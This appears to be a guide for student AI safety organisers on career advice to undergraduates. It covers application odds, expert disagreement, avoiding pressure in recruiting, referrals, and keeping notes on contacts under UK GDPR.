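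Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, so the sample may not represent the profession. He found that the least worried experts knew the least about concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so an organiser can't conclude from the survey that sceptics would worry if they read more.

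Experts also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI, which he defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, was too far away to be worth worrying about. He also cites an earlier survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. AI has advanced so quickly since then that an adviser shouldn't present either figure as current opinion. Some student organisers have planned around powerful AI arriving in 2027. The Chicago organiser thought such short timelines much less likely than most other organisers did, and called this a source of bias. They argued that student groups can achieve most if powerful AI is at least five years away, so students who stay at university should plan for that case. Three Chicago students who took short timelines seriously had dropped out.

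An early date doesn't by itself make dropping out sensible. If the student needs three years to become useful and has only one, she won't have enough time even if she drops out.

People who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies reduce it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls such jobs an important option but says that their impact is hard to assess and that they carry some risk of harm. The main argument for taking them is that the companies will build advanced AI anyway, so it's better if capable people who worry about the danger work there. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always advises against taking them. It argues that the companies' strategy is to build AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, and that they select against research that doesn't help them do this. It adds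 that even interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, could make the next system more efficient.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people at these companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Supporters can argue that one more person would therefore make a real difference, while critics can reply that the small number shows how little the companies value the work. The disagreement depends largely on whether safety staff can delay or change a product when it matters, which a student can ask someone who has had the job. She should also hear how the job could affect her career. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions that former employees find it easy to raise money for new companies, but that a disaster could damage their reputation along with their employer's.

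The last dispute is about how much entry-level research people will still do. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. Some teams were already moving towards AI agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got more from these tools because they could recognise bad code, while juniors often accepted it. But the same employers still strongly preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly, and they wanted more people to manage projects and explain technical work to governments. Teichman hadn't formally checked how well his organisation's 2024 predictions had held up. The student might reasonably practise choosing and judging experiments as well as coding them, since employers on either view would value that.

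### Six applications and a degree

Suppose the student plans to apply to six fellowships and has a 5% chance at each, close to the average acceptance rate at MATS. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six reject her is 0.95^6, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one offer.

The six programmes' decisions probably aren't independent, since all six may reject an advisee for the same reason if she has never finished a research project. People's chances also differ a great deal. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. One reader of a post by Pivotal argued that a few applicants to such programmes have a very good chance and most have almost none.

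To take an extreme version of that reader's point, suppose one in ten students with her record had a 50% chance at every programme and the other nine had no chance anywhere. The average chance per application is still 5%, but her chance of at least one offer falls to just under 10%, because nine times out of ten all six applications fail.

| Assumption about the six applications | Chance of at least one offer |
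|---|---|
| 5% each, independent | 26% |
| One student in ten has 50% each, the rest have none | 10% |
| 5% each, and all six succeed or fail together | 5% |
| 10% each, independent | 47% |

The last row shows what would happen if leaving university gave her enough time to double her chance at each programme. She would still be more likely than not to end up with no offer and no degree. If she applies while enrolled and every programme rejects her, she loses some evenings.

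She also learns from the early results. If the one-in-ten assumption is right, three rejections reduce the chance that she is one of the strong candidates from 10% to about 1.4%. If the outcomes are independent, her fourth application still has a 5% chance. The truth is probably in between. Selection can also go wrong. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, then offered a place after two mentors who were surprised at the result got in touch. So she might send two or three applications before deciding anything, and ask for feedback on each.

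Low odds are a poor reason not to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives the example of an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting in, who spends four hours applying and values that time at £80. A place would give her £7,500, plus career and other benefits that she values at £8,000, but would cost her £3,000 in other earnings. Two per cent of the £12,500 net gain is £250. Pivotal adds £10 for what she learns by applying and subtracts the £80 for her time, which leaves her £180 ahead. The £8,000 is a guess, and without it she would be only £20 ahead.

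Leaving a job or a degree to apply is a much bigger gamble. Dan MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, models someone who takes unpaid time off to look for work in the field. The gamble breaks even when the chance of success per application equals

(yearly cost of being out of work × discount rate) ÷ (applications per year × yearly gain from the new job)

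The discount rate is roughly one divided by the number of years the new job would matter. Suppose a year out costs the student £20,000, she can make 12 applications a year, and she values the new job at £10,000 a year more than her alternative, counting the good it does. If the job would matter for five years, she needs a 3.3% chance of success per application to break even. If she expects AI to make the work obsolete in three years, she needs 5.6%. Believing in short timelines can therefore weaken the case for leaving, unless she also thinks they make each year's work more valuable.

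The model assumes that applications are independent and that people who fail return to their old jobs. MacKinlay considers both assumptions optimistic; a university, for example, may not take a student back. He also points out that anyone who gets a job displaces the next-best candidate, so the gain may be small if the applicants are similar. He recommends applying for a few roles before leaving a job and treating a refused career-transition grant as a sign to stay.

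The student may not have to choose. Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship ran from 29 June to 28 August, when many students are on holiday. If she gets an offer that falls in term time, she can ask her university about suspending her studies. Even with an offer, she would have a temporary place lasting a few weeks or months rather than a job.

### Stating uncertainty

The organiser could tell the student, "In June someone counted 69 AI safety openings at eight organisations, and about four were open to beginners. I don't know how many jobs never get advertised." This tells her the main gap in the evidence and gives her a dated figure that she can check against a newer count, which she couldn't do with "There are loads of jobs in AI safety."

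Numbers are also safer than phrases such as "a decent chance", which may mean 20% to the organiser and 60% to the advisee. An honest answer about her own prospects might be, "MATS takes about one in eighteen. I can't tell whether you're above or below average, because I've never selected anyone." An organiser who knows two people who got in can mention them, along with the number of friends who applied and were rejected.

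On the disputed questions, the organiser can give their own estimate and then someone else's: "I'd say there's a one in ten chance of a catastrophe. My supervisor thinks that's absurd, and she knows more about machine learning than I do." It also helps to tell the student how much the advice depends on the estimate. If the organiser thinks the student should finish her degree whether the chance is 1% or 20%, she can make that decision before settling the argument about AI risk.

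### When to refer her to someone else

A student organiser can share published figures, explain an argument and describe their own applications. They shouldn't tell an advisee whether she can keep her visa, afford to lose a student loan or manage an illness away from home. The university's international office, its money advisers and a doctor can answer those questions. If fear about AI is keeping her awake, the organiser should suggest the doctor or the counselling service before offering a reading list.

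An advisee who is thinking of leaving a degree, turning down a secure job or moving abroad also needs a second adviser. The organiser should refer her before giving an opinion, because she may remember the opinion and never book the second conversation. Her personal tutor can explain what the university allows. Someone who has selected applicants for fellowships can judge her work, and someone who left the field can tell her what it was like to start again.

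Referrals within AI safety need to suit the person. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, almost half of which recommended BlueDot. Applicants who had already taken BlueDot's courses could feel stuck at the beginner stage. The post sorts programmes into a grid by subject and required experience, and lists 80,000 Hours, Probably Good, Successif and High Impact Professionals as advising services that people can approach straight away. The placings are partly guesswork, and one reader objected to seeing SPAR beside a full-time fellowship, but an organiser can use the grid to avoid sending a beginner to MATS or an experienced engineer to an introductory course.

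Common advice may also be wrong for a particular job. The same rejection letters often encourage people to publish their work. But Ben West, who hires generalists, wrote in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that he was sceptical of telling people to write publicly. He would rather they showed success at the work they wanted to be hired for. An organiser who isn't sure which advice applies can help the student write to someone who does the job she wants.

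A good referral names one person or service to try first and the question to ask. In *Learnings from a 'viral' LinkedIn post*, an adviser sends a Londoner a prioritised list that begins with coaching from EA UK, followed by advice on whether to apply for a transition grant. The adviser also warns that the coach may suggest waiting. The organiser could write to the student, "Ask your tutor by Friday whether you can suspend your studies for a term and come back. Please don't withdraw before you've heard."

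## Recognising and reducing pressure

An organiser can send a candid invitation, quote accurate figures about jobs and still leave a student feeling that she can't say no. Pressure is anything that leads her to agree, or act as if she agrees, because refusing would be awkward or have bad consequences for her. Organisers who mean well can cause it without noticing.

### What people have described

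Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, recalls looking up his university's EA group and finding that he could easily book a walk with a committee member, who would tell him about EA and give him career advice. This felt off to him because, although every student society was trying to seem friendly, this one seemed to be trying too hard and reminded him of religious groups. Some people he asked told him confidently that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future income, so he stayed away. He got involved later through older members who never tried to convert him and whose careful reasoning he admired.

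The offer of a walk put Hawking off, but some of what he later heard from organisers worried him more. One admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. The organiser was honest about this and may never have done it, but a student who had heard the remark would have to wonder whether a friendly question about her family was one of those moves.

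A friend of Hawking's at another university had a different complaint. In the first session of an introductory course, the organisers invited criticism and thanked him for his. They then built on the claims he had disputed and never came back to his objections.

A former president of the EA group at Columbia University experienced pressure as a newcomer and later found himself applying it. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-on-ones, and then went to a retreat. After each conversation at the retreat, he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home convinced. Several months later, he decided that he had been duped. Perhaps nobody he met was pushy, but a newcomer who hears the same opinion from dozens of people may treat each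 repetition as independent evidence, even if they all got it from the same few books.

As president, he asked the five participants in his introductory course which problem they thought most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He put his time into getting those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities. It went well socially, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously, even though he knew that wasn't necessarily the goal. He has since resigned and left the movement.

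*Are we cooked?*, a blog post by a Carnegie Mellon student, gives a more recent and mixed account of a weekend workshop run in March 2026 by the AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard. He had always wanted an academic career and hadn't expected pushback for it. At the workshop, people argued that AI might automate research within two or three years, and questioned how much impact he would have as an academic. He spent one day talking and thinking from ten in the morning until five the next morning. For a couple of days afterwards he felt "alone", and he learned that other people who go to these workshops feel the same. But he found the trip eye-opening, thought the criticism of his plan was fair, and still intends to go to graduate school.

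Some academics have reacted similarly to the whole field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both were describing attitudes to a research community, not to career conversations. Saphra also says safety research is now a very hot topic in computer science departments. At Georgia Tech, the doctoral student Glenn Matlin treats the AI safety student group "like a third lab" and has recruited many undergraduates from it for his own projects. Still, students may hear the older view from lecturers who formed their opinion ten years ago.

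Other accounts are positive. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* describes a researcher who was considering work on self-driving cars while re-examining his faith and working out what he valued. In advising, he discussed hard questions about the long-term effects of AI and whether they should influence his career, and he later chose AI safety. Someone rethinking his faith may badly want a person to think aloud with, but he may also be unusually easy to push, so the adviser has to be more careful with him than with someone whose mind is made up.

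### Differences in age and standing

Hawking advises organisers to assume that they seem more authoritative, and harder to criticise, than they think they do. The organiser from the fair, for example, is only a year ahead of the student and thinks of themselves as an ordinary third-year, but they have read far more about AI safety and seem to know everyone in the room.

Research by the psychologist Vanessa Bohns suggests that people who make requests generally underestimate how hard it is to refuse them. In one study, participants asked strangers to write the word "pickle" in pen in what looked like a library book. They predicted that 28% would agree, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Why "Yes" Is More Powerful Than "No"* reports that more than 64% did, many with visible reluctance. A Daily Maverick article on the same research explains that people who ask tend to overlook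 how much the other person wants to avoid embarrassment. Agreeing to deface a book is fairly similar to agreeing to join a reading group, though very different from choosing a career. An organiser who thinks someone could easily have turned down an invitation is probably underestimating how hard that was.

One warning sign for the organiser is a student who agrees with everything and asks only what to read next. The student may notice her own relief when the conversation ends. A Finnish data scientist who helped run her local EA group describes this in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She had a master's degree and years of paid experience in machine learning, so she probably knew more about the technology than many of the people she talked to. But in discussions she slipped into what she called "me but AI safety compatible", using the right jargon and speaking of AI safety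 as something "we" should work on. After her course meetings, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed.

She couldn't access her own intuitions in that mode, so the discussions changed only the views she was performing. An organiser would think they were making progress while her real doubts went unanswered.

Organisers often try to reduce pressure by telling people that they are free to refuse. But earlier research found that this tends to make more people comply, and that stressing the right to refuse does little to make them feel freer. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) tested an alternative in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*. An experimenter asked participants to unlock their phones and hand them over to be checked in another room. Some participants were told that they could refuse, and others were told to say "I'd rather not" if they wanted to refuse.

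On a seven-point scale of how free they felt to say no, the people who were given the words averaged 4.71 and the others 4.25. In a second experiment with 323 people, the experimenters made the wording of the two requests more distinct, and the averages were 4.83 and 4.51. Fewer people handed over their phones when they were given the words (70% against 80% in the first experiment, 78% against 83% in the second), but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

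An organiser can borrow the idea by saying, "If the reading group isn't for you, just say 'not for me' and I won't ask again." This will probably make the student a little more comfortable. But most people in the experiments still handed over their phones, so the organiser shouldn't take a yes as proof that the student wanted to come. The organiser can also ask by email. Research cited by Schlund and her co-authors suggests that this leads to more voluntary agreement than asking face to face.

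### Urgency

An organiser who thinks AI could soon cause a catastrophe will find it hard to watch a student take a term to decide. They may believe they are treating her as an adult by telling her how little time is left. A commenter on the Columbia president's account, himself very worried about the next five to ten years, wrote that someone who thinks the end of the world is imminent can see a person who disagrees as at best useless and at worst harmful.

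The organiser can watch for impatience in themselves and for deadlines that only they have set. A student may have to decide by Friday because a fellowship closes then, but "You need to decide soon" usually has no such reason behind it. The student can ask herself what would go wrong if she waited two weeks. If she can't name anything but still feels that she mustn't wait, she is responding to the organiser's mood.

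The committee could reduce pressure by agreeing on a fixed delay. It would never ask for an answer to a career question on the day the question comes up, and it would suggest taking two weeks over anything that would be hard to undo. Two weeks is a short wait even on short timelines. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that companies will develop AGI by 2030, about three years away, and two weeks is a little over 1% of that time. Lawsen, the former manager of its advisers, has discussed the feeling that one must work directly on AI immediately as a common mistake in career planning.

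Workshops and retreats need more care because the student can't easily go home and check what she has heard. The Columbia president pointed out that a participant who hears confident claims about an unfamiliar subject for five days has no time to look for counterarguments, and that disagreeing with the hosts feels risky in a strange place. Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, replied that its workshops were deliberately intense too. Many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, but in that commenter's experience they taught ways of thinking and never argued for AI safety. A student group could similarly keep career decisions out of its retreats and offer one-on-ones a week or two later.

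### A moral demand

If AI might kill everyone and the student could help prevent it, taking a job at a trading firm can start to look selfish. The student can draw that conclusion from the argument even if the organiser never says it. Turning down a reading group then feels to the student like admitting that she doesn't care whether people die.

This pressure drives some people away and keeps others in work they don't believe in. One of Hawking's friends cares a great deal about doing good and is following a career path that 80,000 Hours recommends. After an introductory talk she got the impression that EA was a bit "totalising" and that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join at all. A British organiser describes knowing many people who aren't convinced by AI safety but feel obliged to work on it, because they have absorbed the message that it is objectively the most important thing.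 They can't explain their work without referring to what somebody else wrote.

A student may apologise for her plans, saying something like "I know it's a bit selfish, but I'd like to live near my parents". The organiser should take this as a sign that she thinks they are judging her, and consider whether they are. The student may notice that she is arguing with herself about whether she is a good person, when she had meant to decide where to work next summer.

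The Finnish data scientist had worried that her friends in the group would think she didn't care about the future of humanity. She eventually asked them whether they would still be friends if she decided she didn't know what to think about AI safety and didn't want to spend more time finding out. They talked for a few hours. The friends said they would, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she began to work actively against AI safety. She concluded that the expectation had mostly been her own.

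Asking that question took courage, and a newcomer won't ask it of someone she met at a stall. The organiser can answer it unprompted: "Plenty of people I like think I'm wrong about this, and some of them come to our film nights." This has to be true, and students will soon find out if it isn't. Hawking doesn't mind a group giving out free pizza at a discussion. But if people get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety is a big deal, he expects some will say it to get them.

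The Columbia president noticed a subtler reward for agreeing. Once he called himself an AI safety person, nobody asked him why, but when he began to have doubts, he had to defend them. He wished experienced members would ask newcomers why they take AI safety seriously. When organisers ask people who agree with them the same question, disagreement stands out less, and the organisers learn which new recruits are only repeating what they have heard.

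### Advisers who control opportunities

A career adviser is useful partly because of the people they know. In 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice*, the DeepMind researcher Zac Kenton says introductions from the organisation played a big part in getting him an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He says 80,000 Hours also helped him win a grant for research related to AI safety. Kenton's experience was good, but an advisee might keep quiet about her doubts for fear of missing out on such help.

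*AI Uplift for Careers* mentions that the headhunters at 80,000 Hours can match someone to a role much more easily from a detailed picture of her goals and interests than from a LinkedIn profile. An advisee who knows this has a reason to describe the goals she thinks a recruiter wants to hear. Student organisers have less to offer, but a place on a selective course or a free trip to a workshop matters a lot to a nineteen-year-old.

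Sometimes both people gain from the student's interest. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why anyone would choose mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of safety research. They wrote that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." A student can drift into a field this way without anyone pushing her.

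An adviser may notice that the advisee is answering as if in a job interview, mentioning no doubts or bad weeks. They may also notice that they mentioned a friend at a research institute before asking what she thinks of AI risk. The advisee can ask herself whether she has left out a doubt because of who the adviser knows.

The clearest remedy is to have different people advise and select, which a large organisation can arrange more easily than a committee of four. When one person has to do both, they can explain at the start what they base introductions on. *Transparency for improving weird feelings around community* suggests that the organiser say they are working on a particular project, are looking for people who are excited about it, and would be happy for anyone else to find collaborators on the things they care about most. The student then knows that help with AI safety jobs depends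 on her interest in AI safety, which is reasonable, but she may still exaggerate that interest. The organiser can reduce this risk by dealing with any favour that doesn't depend on her views, such as an introduction to a doctoral student, before the conversation turns to AI.

### How far to trust the accounts

More people almost certainly feel pressured than complain about it. Hawking points out that when someone comes to an introductory talk and never returns, the organisers don't usually learn why. If they ask, she owes them no explanation and may give a vague one so that they leave her alone. It is especially hard to tell zealous people that their zeal made you uncomfortable.

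An organiser in Cambridge overheard some of these opinions at a freshers' fair, from a stall for another project just beyond the EA stall. About ten groups of three people came past discussing whether EA was a cult, presumably out of earshot of the people at the EA stall. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people walked through that day, so the organiser put the share at 1–2%. This figure doesn't measure how many people were put off, because most visitors probably never stopped at the EA stall and the organiser could hear only those who talked loudly nearby.

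There are also reasons to discount the published accounts. They are few, they come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and most describe EA groups as they were several years ago. The Columbia president admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended, and suspected that he was overestimating organisers' influence, since the people who become most involved tend to arrive with similar views. Hawking supports his argument with two invented students, a sceptic whom the group loses and an aimless believer whom it keeps. A commenter replied that one could just as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who doesn't.

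Josh, who wrote *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* with Lucy, started his group in British Columbia partly in the hope that strong arguments would be enough to change many students' plans, because students often put so little thought into their careers. The group's survey suggested that strong arguments were not enough. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants, out of more than 50, who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group played a causal role for at least some of them. This is evidence against the idea that organisers can talk students into anything, but students can still feel pressured by a conversation that doesn't change their plans.

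The positive accounts are biased in the other direction, because 80,000 Hours chooses which stories to publish about its own service. None of this evidence shows what share of conversations feel pressured. A group could learn something about its own conversations by following Hawking's suggestion to offer pizza in exchange for feedback from people who left its course. They would probably speak more freely to someone who isn't on the committee.

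### The case for persuading people

Defenders of active recruiting think the critics make too much of ordinary behaviour. Climate groups, churches and political parties all try to win people over, and students expect it. The defenders also argue that an organiser who sincerely believes AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't help a student by staying silent for fear of influencing them.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues from surveys and many conversations that past efforts to recruit and train people had large, predictable effects on those who now work in AI safety. One commenter was struck by how much personal connections and direct encouragement had mattered in its stories. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific project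 to recruit or train people as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. Many of these people are presumably glad somebody encouraged them, but the survey couldn't include anyone who felt pushed and left the field.

One commenter on Hawking's essay argued against changing course over the remarks at the Cambridge fair. The commenter didn't want the movement to give up useful tools for fear of "a few sarcastic teenagers", and would rather hear from capable people who share at least some of its goals, have thought hard about them and have decided not to take part. The Cambridge organiser replied that the teenagers were students at a leading university, many of whom would go on to influential jobs. The organiser also thought a group can change how it recruits much more easily than it can change its ideas.

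The commenter is right that mockery from passers-by is a poor reason to drop a method that helps people. But the Columbia president and the Finnish data scientist both ran groups and put a great deal of time into the movement, and one of them left it. They are the kind of critics the commenter asked for, and both describe pressure.

Most of the remedies also don't require an organiser to stop persuading. The student can repeat a good argument to a sceptical friend later and see whether it still seems good. If she agreed only because the organiser visibly hoped she would, she will probably have changed her mind by the time she gets home.

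### The creepiness rule

Hawking's rule of thumb for organisers is not to do anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. He adds that organisers' sense of what is normal often differs from that of other students, so they should ask a few friends outside EA before trying something new.

The rule works well for things the student doesn't see. A committee might privately rank newcomers by how close they are to "converting", or decide which member should befriend whom. Prepared scripts raise the same worry, as do notes kept about the student without asking her. An organiser can see the problem with any of these just by imagining how the student would react if she found out.

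It helps much less against the kinds of pressure described above, most of which are open. Few people would call it creepy for an organiser to say that time is short, or to look disappointed when a student chooses medicine. People at the retreat openly told the future Columbia president what they believed, and he went home convinced even though he knew he shouldn't change his mind too much.

The rule also forbids some harmless things. In 2018 someone told the organisers of EA London that giving out free books made them look like a cult, and compared it to handing out Bibles. But a free book does little harm to a student who never opens it. A group in Boston lends its books instead, which is cheaper and gives people a reason to finish them. The rule is also unclear about how many people count as "many" and whose reaction matters. An organiser's friends are probably used to the organiser's habits,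 so they may approve of things that would alarm a stranger.

*Transparency for improving weird feelings around community* recommends telling people openly about practices that might make them uncomfortable. For example, if a group's dinners start with its less strange ideas and work up to the stranger ones, the organiser can say so at the first dinner and explain why. If an organiser would be embarrassed to explain a practice, that is a good reason to reconsider it. The post acknowledges that openness won't fix every problem and that it takes some social skill. Embarrassment is also an unreliable check, because an organiser convinced that the world is at stake may not feel much of it. Openness can even add to the pressure, as when an organiser says, "I'll be honest, I'd be gutted if you didn't do this."

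So an organiser needs to ask a second question about what happens in the open, which is whether someone who says no will lose anything besides the thing she turned down. The walk that put Hawking off wasn't secret, since the group advertised it, and it spasses this second test too as long as the committee member is just as friendly afterwards to people who aren't interested. But a walk alone with a stranger is hard to leave halfway. The group could have offered an hour in a café instead, where two or three committee members answer questions and anyone can finish their coffee and go.

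## Keeping notes and following up

By the time the student leaves, the organiser has promised her the name of a former intern, an introduction to a climate researcher and an article on AI safety. An organiser who holds ten of these conversations a term will soon forget what they promised to whom unless they write some of it down. The student won't normally see the notes or know who reads them later.

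### What groups write down

Many groups keep notes on their contacts, and the next step planned for each, in a database often called a CRM (customer relationship management). EA Oxford used HubSpot, which companies use to track customers. Thomas told organisers to check it to see whether a newcomer had borrowed one of the group's books, so that they could ask what she thought of it. Few students would mind this, since they know who lent them the book.

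EA London kept a spreadsheet showing whom its organiser was meeting, where and when, and what stage of the process each person had reached. The organiser took notes during the meeting and emailed them to the person afterwards, along with links and introductions. Someone who had come for career advice got a feedback form about three months later. After a year, the organiser sent a short email asking only what the person had changed in their career, donations or life as a result.

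Lawsen, who used to manage the advisers at 80,000 Hours, explained in 2023 that the team recorded the overwhelming majority of calls and shared many of them with colleagues for feedback, with the advisee's permission for both. He had given substantial feedback on more than 100 calls. Colleagues also reviewed his calls, and one warned him that an advisee might have felt intimidated at the start of a conversation. Recordings can protect advisees in such cases, because someone who feels intimidated is unlikely to complain.

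A transcript includes personal details that an adviser taking notes by hand can leave out, such as what the advisee said about her father's illness. 80,000 Hours' *Website Privacy Notice*, last updated in May 2026, says that staff use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to transcribe advising calls and help draft follow-up emails. A student organiser can do much the same with a note-taking program on a video call. They should ask the advisee before switching it on, and offer to switch it off if the conversation becomes personal.

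The AI career adviser from 80,000 Hours displays the warning "Admins may review conversations" just below the text box. This is a good place for it because users see it before they write anything.

### How notes reach employers

80,000 Hours also draws up lists of promising candidates for hiring managers. It has called this work headhunting, then sourcing, and now headhunting again. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it paused the programme in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. It sent out 1,416 names from 98 searches that year and 3,960 names from 129 searches in 2024, so the average list grew from about 14 names to about 31.

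Each search used to take a staff member two to five hours. In April 2025 the team launched an automated version, in which the hiring manager fills in a form, an LLM generates a list, and a person checks it and sends it. This can take as little as five minutes of human work. The staff said they were very unsure how well the automated searches compared with human ones.

The programme has since grown. De Santis reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter of 2026, and more than 40 people placed since 2025. 80,000 Hours staff add in *Talent Database Lead*, a job advertisement from that summer, that hiring managers approached suggested candidates over 2,000 times that quarter. They estimate a one in six chance that the person eventually hired is on the list they sent. This gives advisees who want to work in AI safety a good reason to be in the database.

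When 80,000 Hours first did this work, its recruiters wanted to know whether a candidate had the right skills, cared about the same problems as the hiring manager and would accept an offer. Recruiters can see a candidate's skills on a CV but learn little from it about the other two, which people discuss in career conversations. The new hire described in the 2026 advertisement would work with the advising team and others to collect "useful, shareable candidate information as a natural part of the user experience".

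Automation makes it more important that this information is accurate. A headhunter who remembers an advisee can correct an old note because they know she has since changed her mind about policy work. Someone who spends five minutes checking a whole list can't do that for every name. If a note reads "not confident at maths" because the advisee had just had a bad exam, it could keep her off lists for years, and she wouldn't challenge it because she wouldn't know about the searches. 80,000 Hours' privacy notice doesn't specify whether call transcripts feed into these searches, and an advisee could reasonably ask.

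### What advisees are told about sharing

The rules on sharing people's details have become stricter. 80,000 Hours' *Recruiting terms & privacy policy* (2019) treated applying for or using the recruiting service as consent, and staff could pass people's details directly to an employer. Those terms remained in force until July 2025, although by 2024 the organization was telling people interested in advising that they could opt in to being recommended for roles.

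In its current notice, 80,000 Hours promises to get an advisee's explicit consent before sharing her details with outside organisations or experts for this purpose. It also promises never to take payment for sharing them and to avoid passing on sensitive or unnecessary information. She can email to ask that some or all of what she says stay between her and her adviser, and the staff will try to comply unless, for example, the law or someone's safety requires otherwise.

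How much this protects her depends on what she thinks she is agreeing to. 80,000 Hours offers introductions to hiring managers on its late-2026 advising page but doesn't mention candidate lists there. Someone who has read only that page may expect her adviser to send one email about her to one employer. It would be clearer to ask, "May our headhunters search your details with AI and send your name to employers you haven't heard of?"

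An earlier form from 80,000 Hours began by asking whether people were happy for staff to share their answers with organisations and individuals doing longtermist work. It warned that these might include more than 100 donors and entrepreneurs. This was candid, but nobody who agreed could have known everyone who might see their answers. Some of the potential recipients recommended grants for the Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. *Fill out this census*, a survey of people interested in reducing risks from AI, also told respondents who would see their answers and how to view, change or delete them. It required only a name, an email address and a LinkedIn profile or CV.

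If someone applies to 80,000 Hours on another person's recommendation, the staff may tell the recommender whether the application succeeded, unless the applicant asks them not to on the form. Student organisers can mention this when they suggest applying, so that students who would want to keep a rejection private know to opt out.

### Whether it is acceptable to keep a database

The objection to these databases is that they can share what a student meant to tell only one person. If she mentions her family's money troubles over coffee and the organiser records this without asking, the whole committee can read it, and so can next year's committee, whom she has never met. When organisers argued about this online, one called it an invasion of privacy.

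Others replied that campus clubs do this all the time. Fraternities and sororities track who comes to which events, and student newspapers count how many articles someone has written before letting them join the staff. A former sorority recruiter thought community organisers should obviously keep such records. Her sorority did, though it called its database something like a "Potential New Member Sheet".

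Another participant went back and forth on whether to keep a contact database. At first they thought it was basic good practice. Then they remembered that the leaders of their own student group had never kept one, as far as they knew, and that they might have found it a bit creepy. They eventually decided that an advocacy group differs from friends who share a hobby, and that student groups lose so much when their leaders graduate that it would be foolhardy not to keep records.

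These are good arguments for keeping some records. A student who writes for the newspaper expects the editor to count her articles, and a new committee needs to know who has offered to run the reading course. But neither the editor nor the committee needs to know why the student is short of money.

The more promising reply was that a database is fine if people know about it. One organiser, from a group outside EA that discusses sensitive subjects, asks people whether they would mind some notes, so that the organiser can introduce them to members they have something in common with. This gives people a reason they can weigh before agreeing. However, the organiser deliberately avoids asking, "Can we put you in our database?", and someone who agrees to notes for an introduction hasn't obviously agreed to a permanent file.

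### What the law requires in Britain and the EU

The UK GDPR is Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so an organiser's private diary is probably exempt, but a committee's shared database very likely isn't. A society that belongs to a students' union should ask the union whose privacy notice applies and which software it may use.

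A group must tell people what it does with their information. *The right to be informed* (2018), by the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains when to tell them under the EU regulation as it then applied in Britain. If the information comes from the student herself, the group should tell her when collecting it. If a lecturer recommended her, the group must tell her within a month, or sooner if it writes to her or passes her details on before then.

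The group has to explain who it is, why it wants the information and on what legal basis, who will receive it, how long the group will keep it and what rights the person has. These include the right to complain to the regulator, and the ICO's *What privacy information should we provide?* says British organisations should provide the regulator's contact details. The sign-up sheet at the fair can carry two sentences and a link to the rest.

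The law often lets a group keep ordinary notes about a student without her consent. The group can rely on "legitimate interests", which means that it has a good reason to keep the notes and her own interests don't outweigh it. A group that records her degree subject without asking may be within the law, but it probably isn't if it never tells her that it keeps records. It should still ask before keeping notes of a private conversation, because she is likely to assume that there won't be any.

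The ICO's *Special category data* lists the types of information that have extra protection: political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, race, ethnic origin, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and some biometric data. A group needs a second legal justification to record any of these, which it must choose before it starts and should document. The University of Glasgow's *Special Category Data* lists explicit consent first among the possible justifications.

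Guesses can count as special category data too. In April 2024 the ICO revised its guidance *What is special category data?* so that it no longer focuses on how certain an inference is. An organiser who writes "seems depressed?" therefore can't assume that the question mark exempts the note.

Conversations about AI safety often touch on protected subjects. Advisers may ask whether future people matter as much as people alive today, and the answer could well count as a philosophical belief. A wish to work in AI safety is probably a career interest, but the boundary between the two isn't clear. 80,000 Hours treats philosophical, political and religious beliefs as sensitive when they relate to an advisee's views on its focus areas. A student group can mostly avoid the problem by recording what an advisee wants to do and leaving out her beliefs. It should also leave out diagnoses, medication and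 remarks about her mental health.

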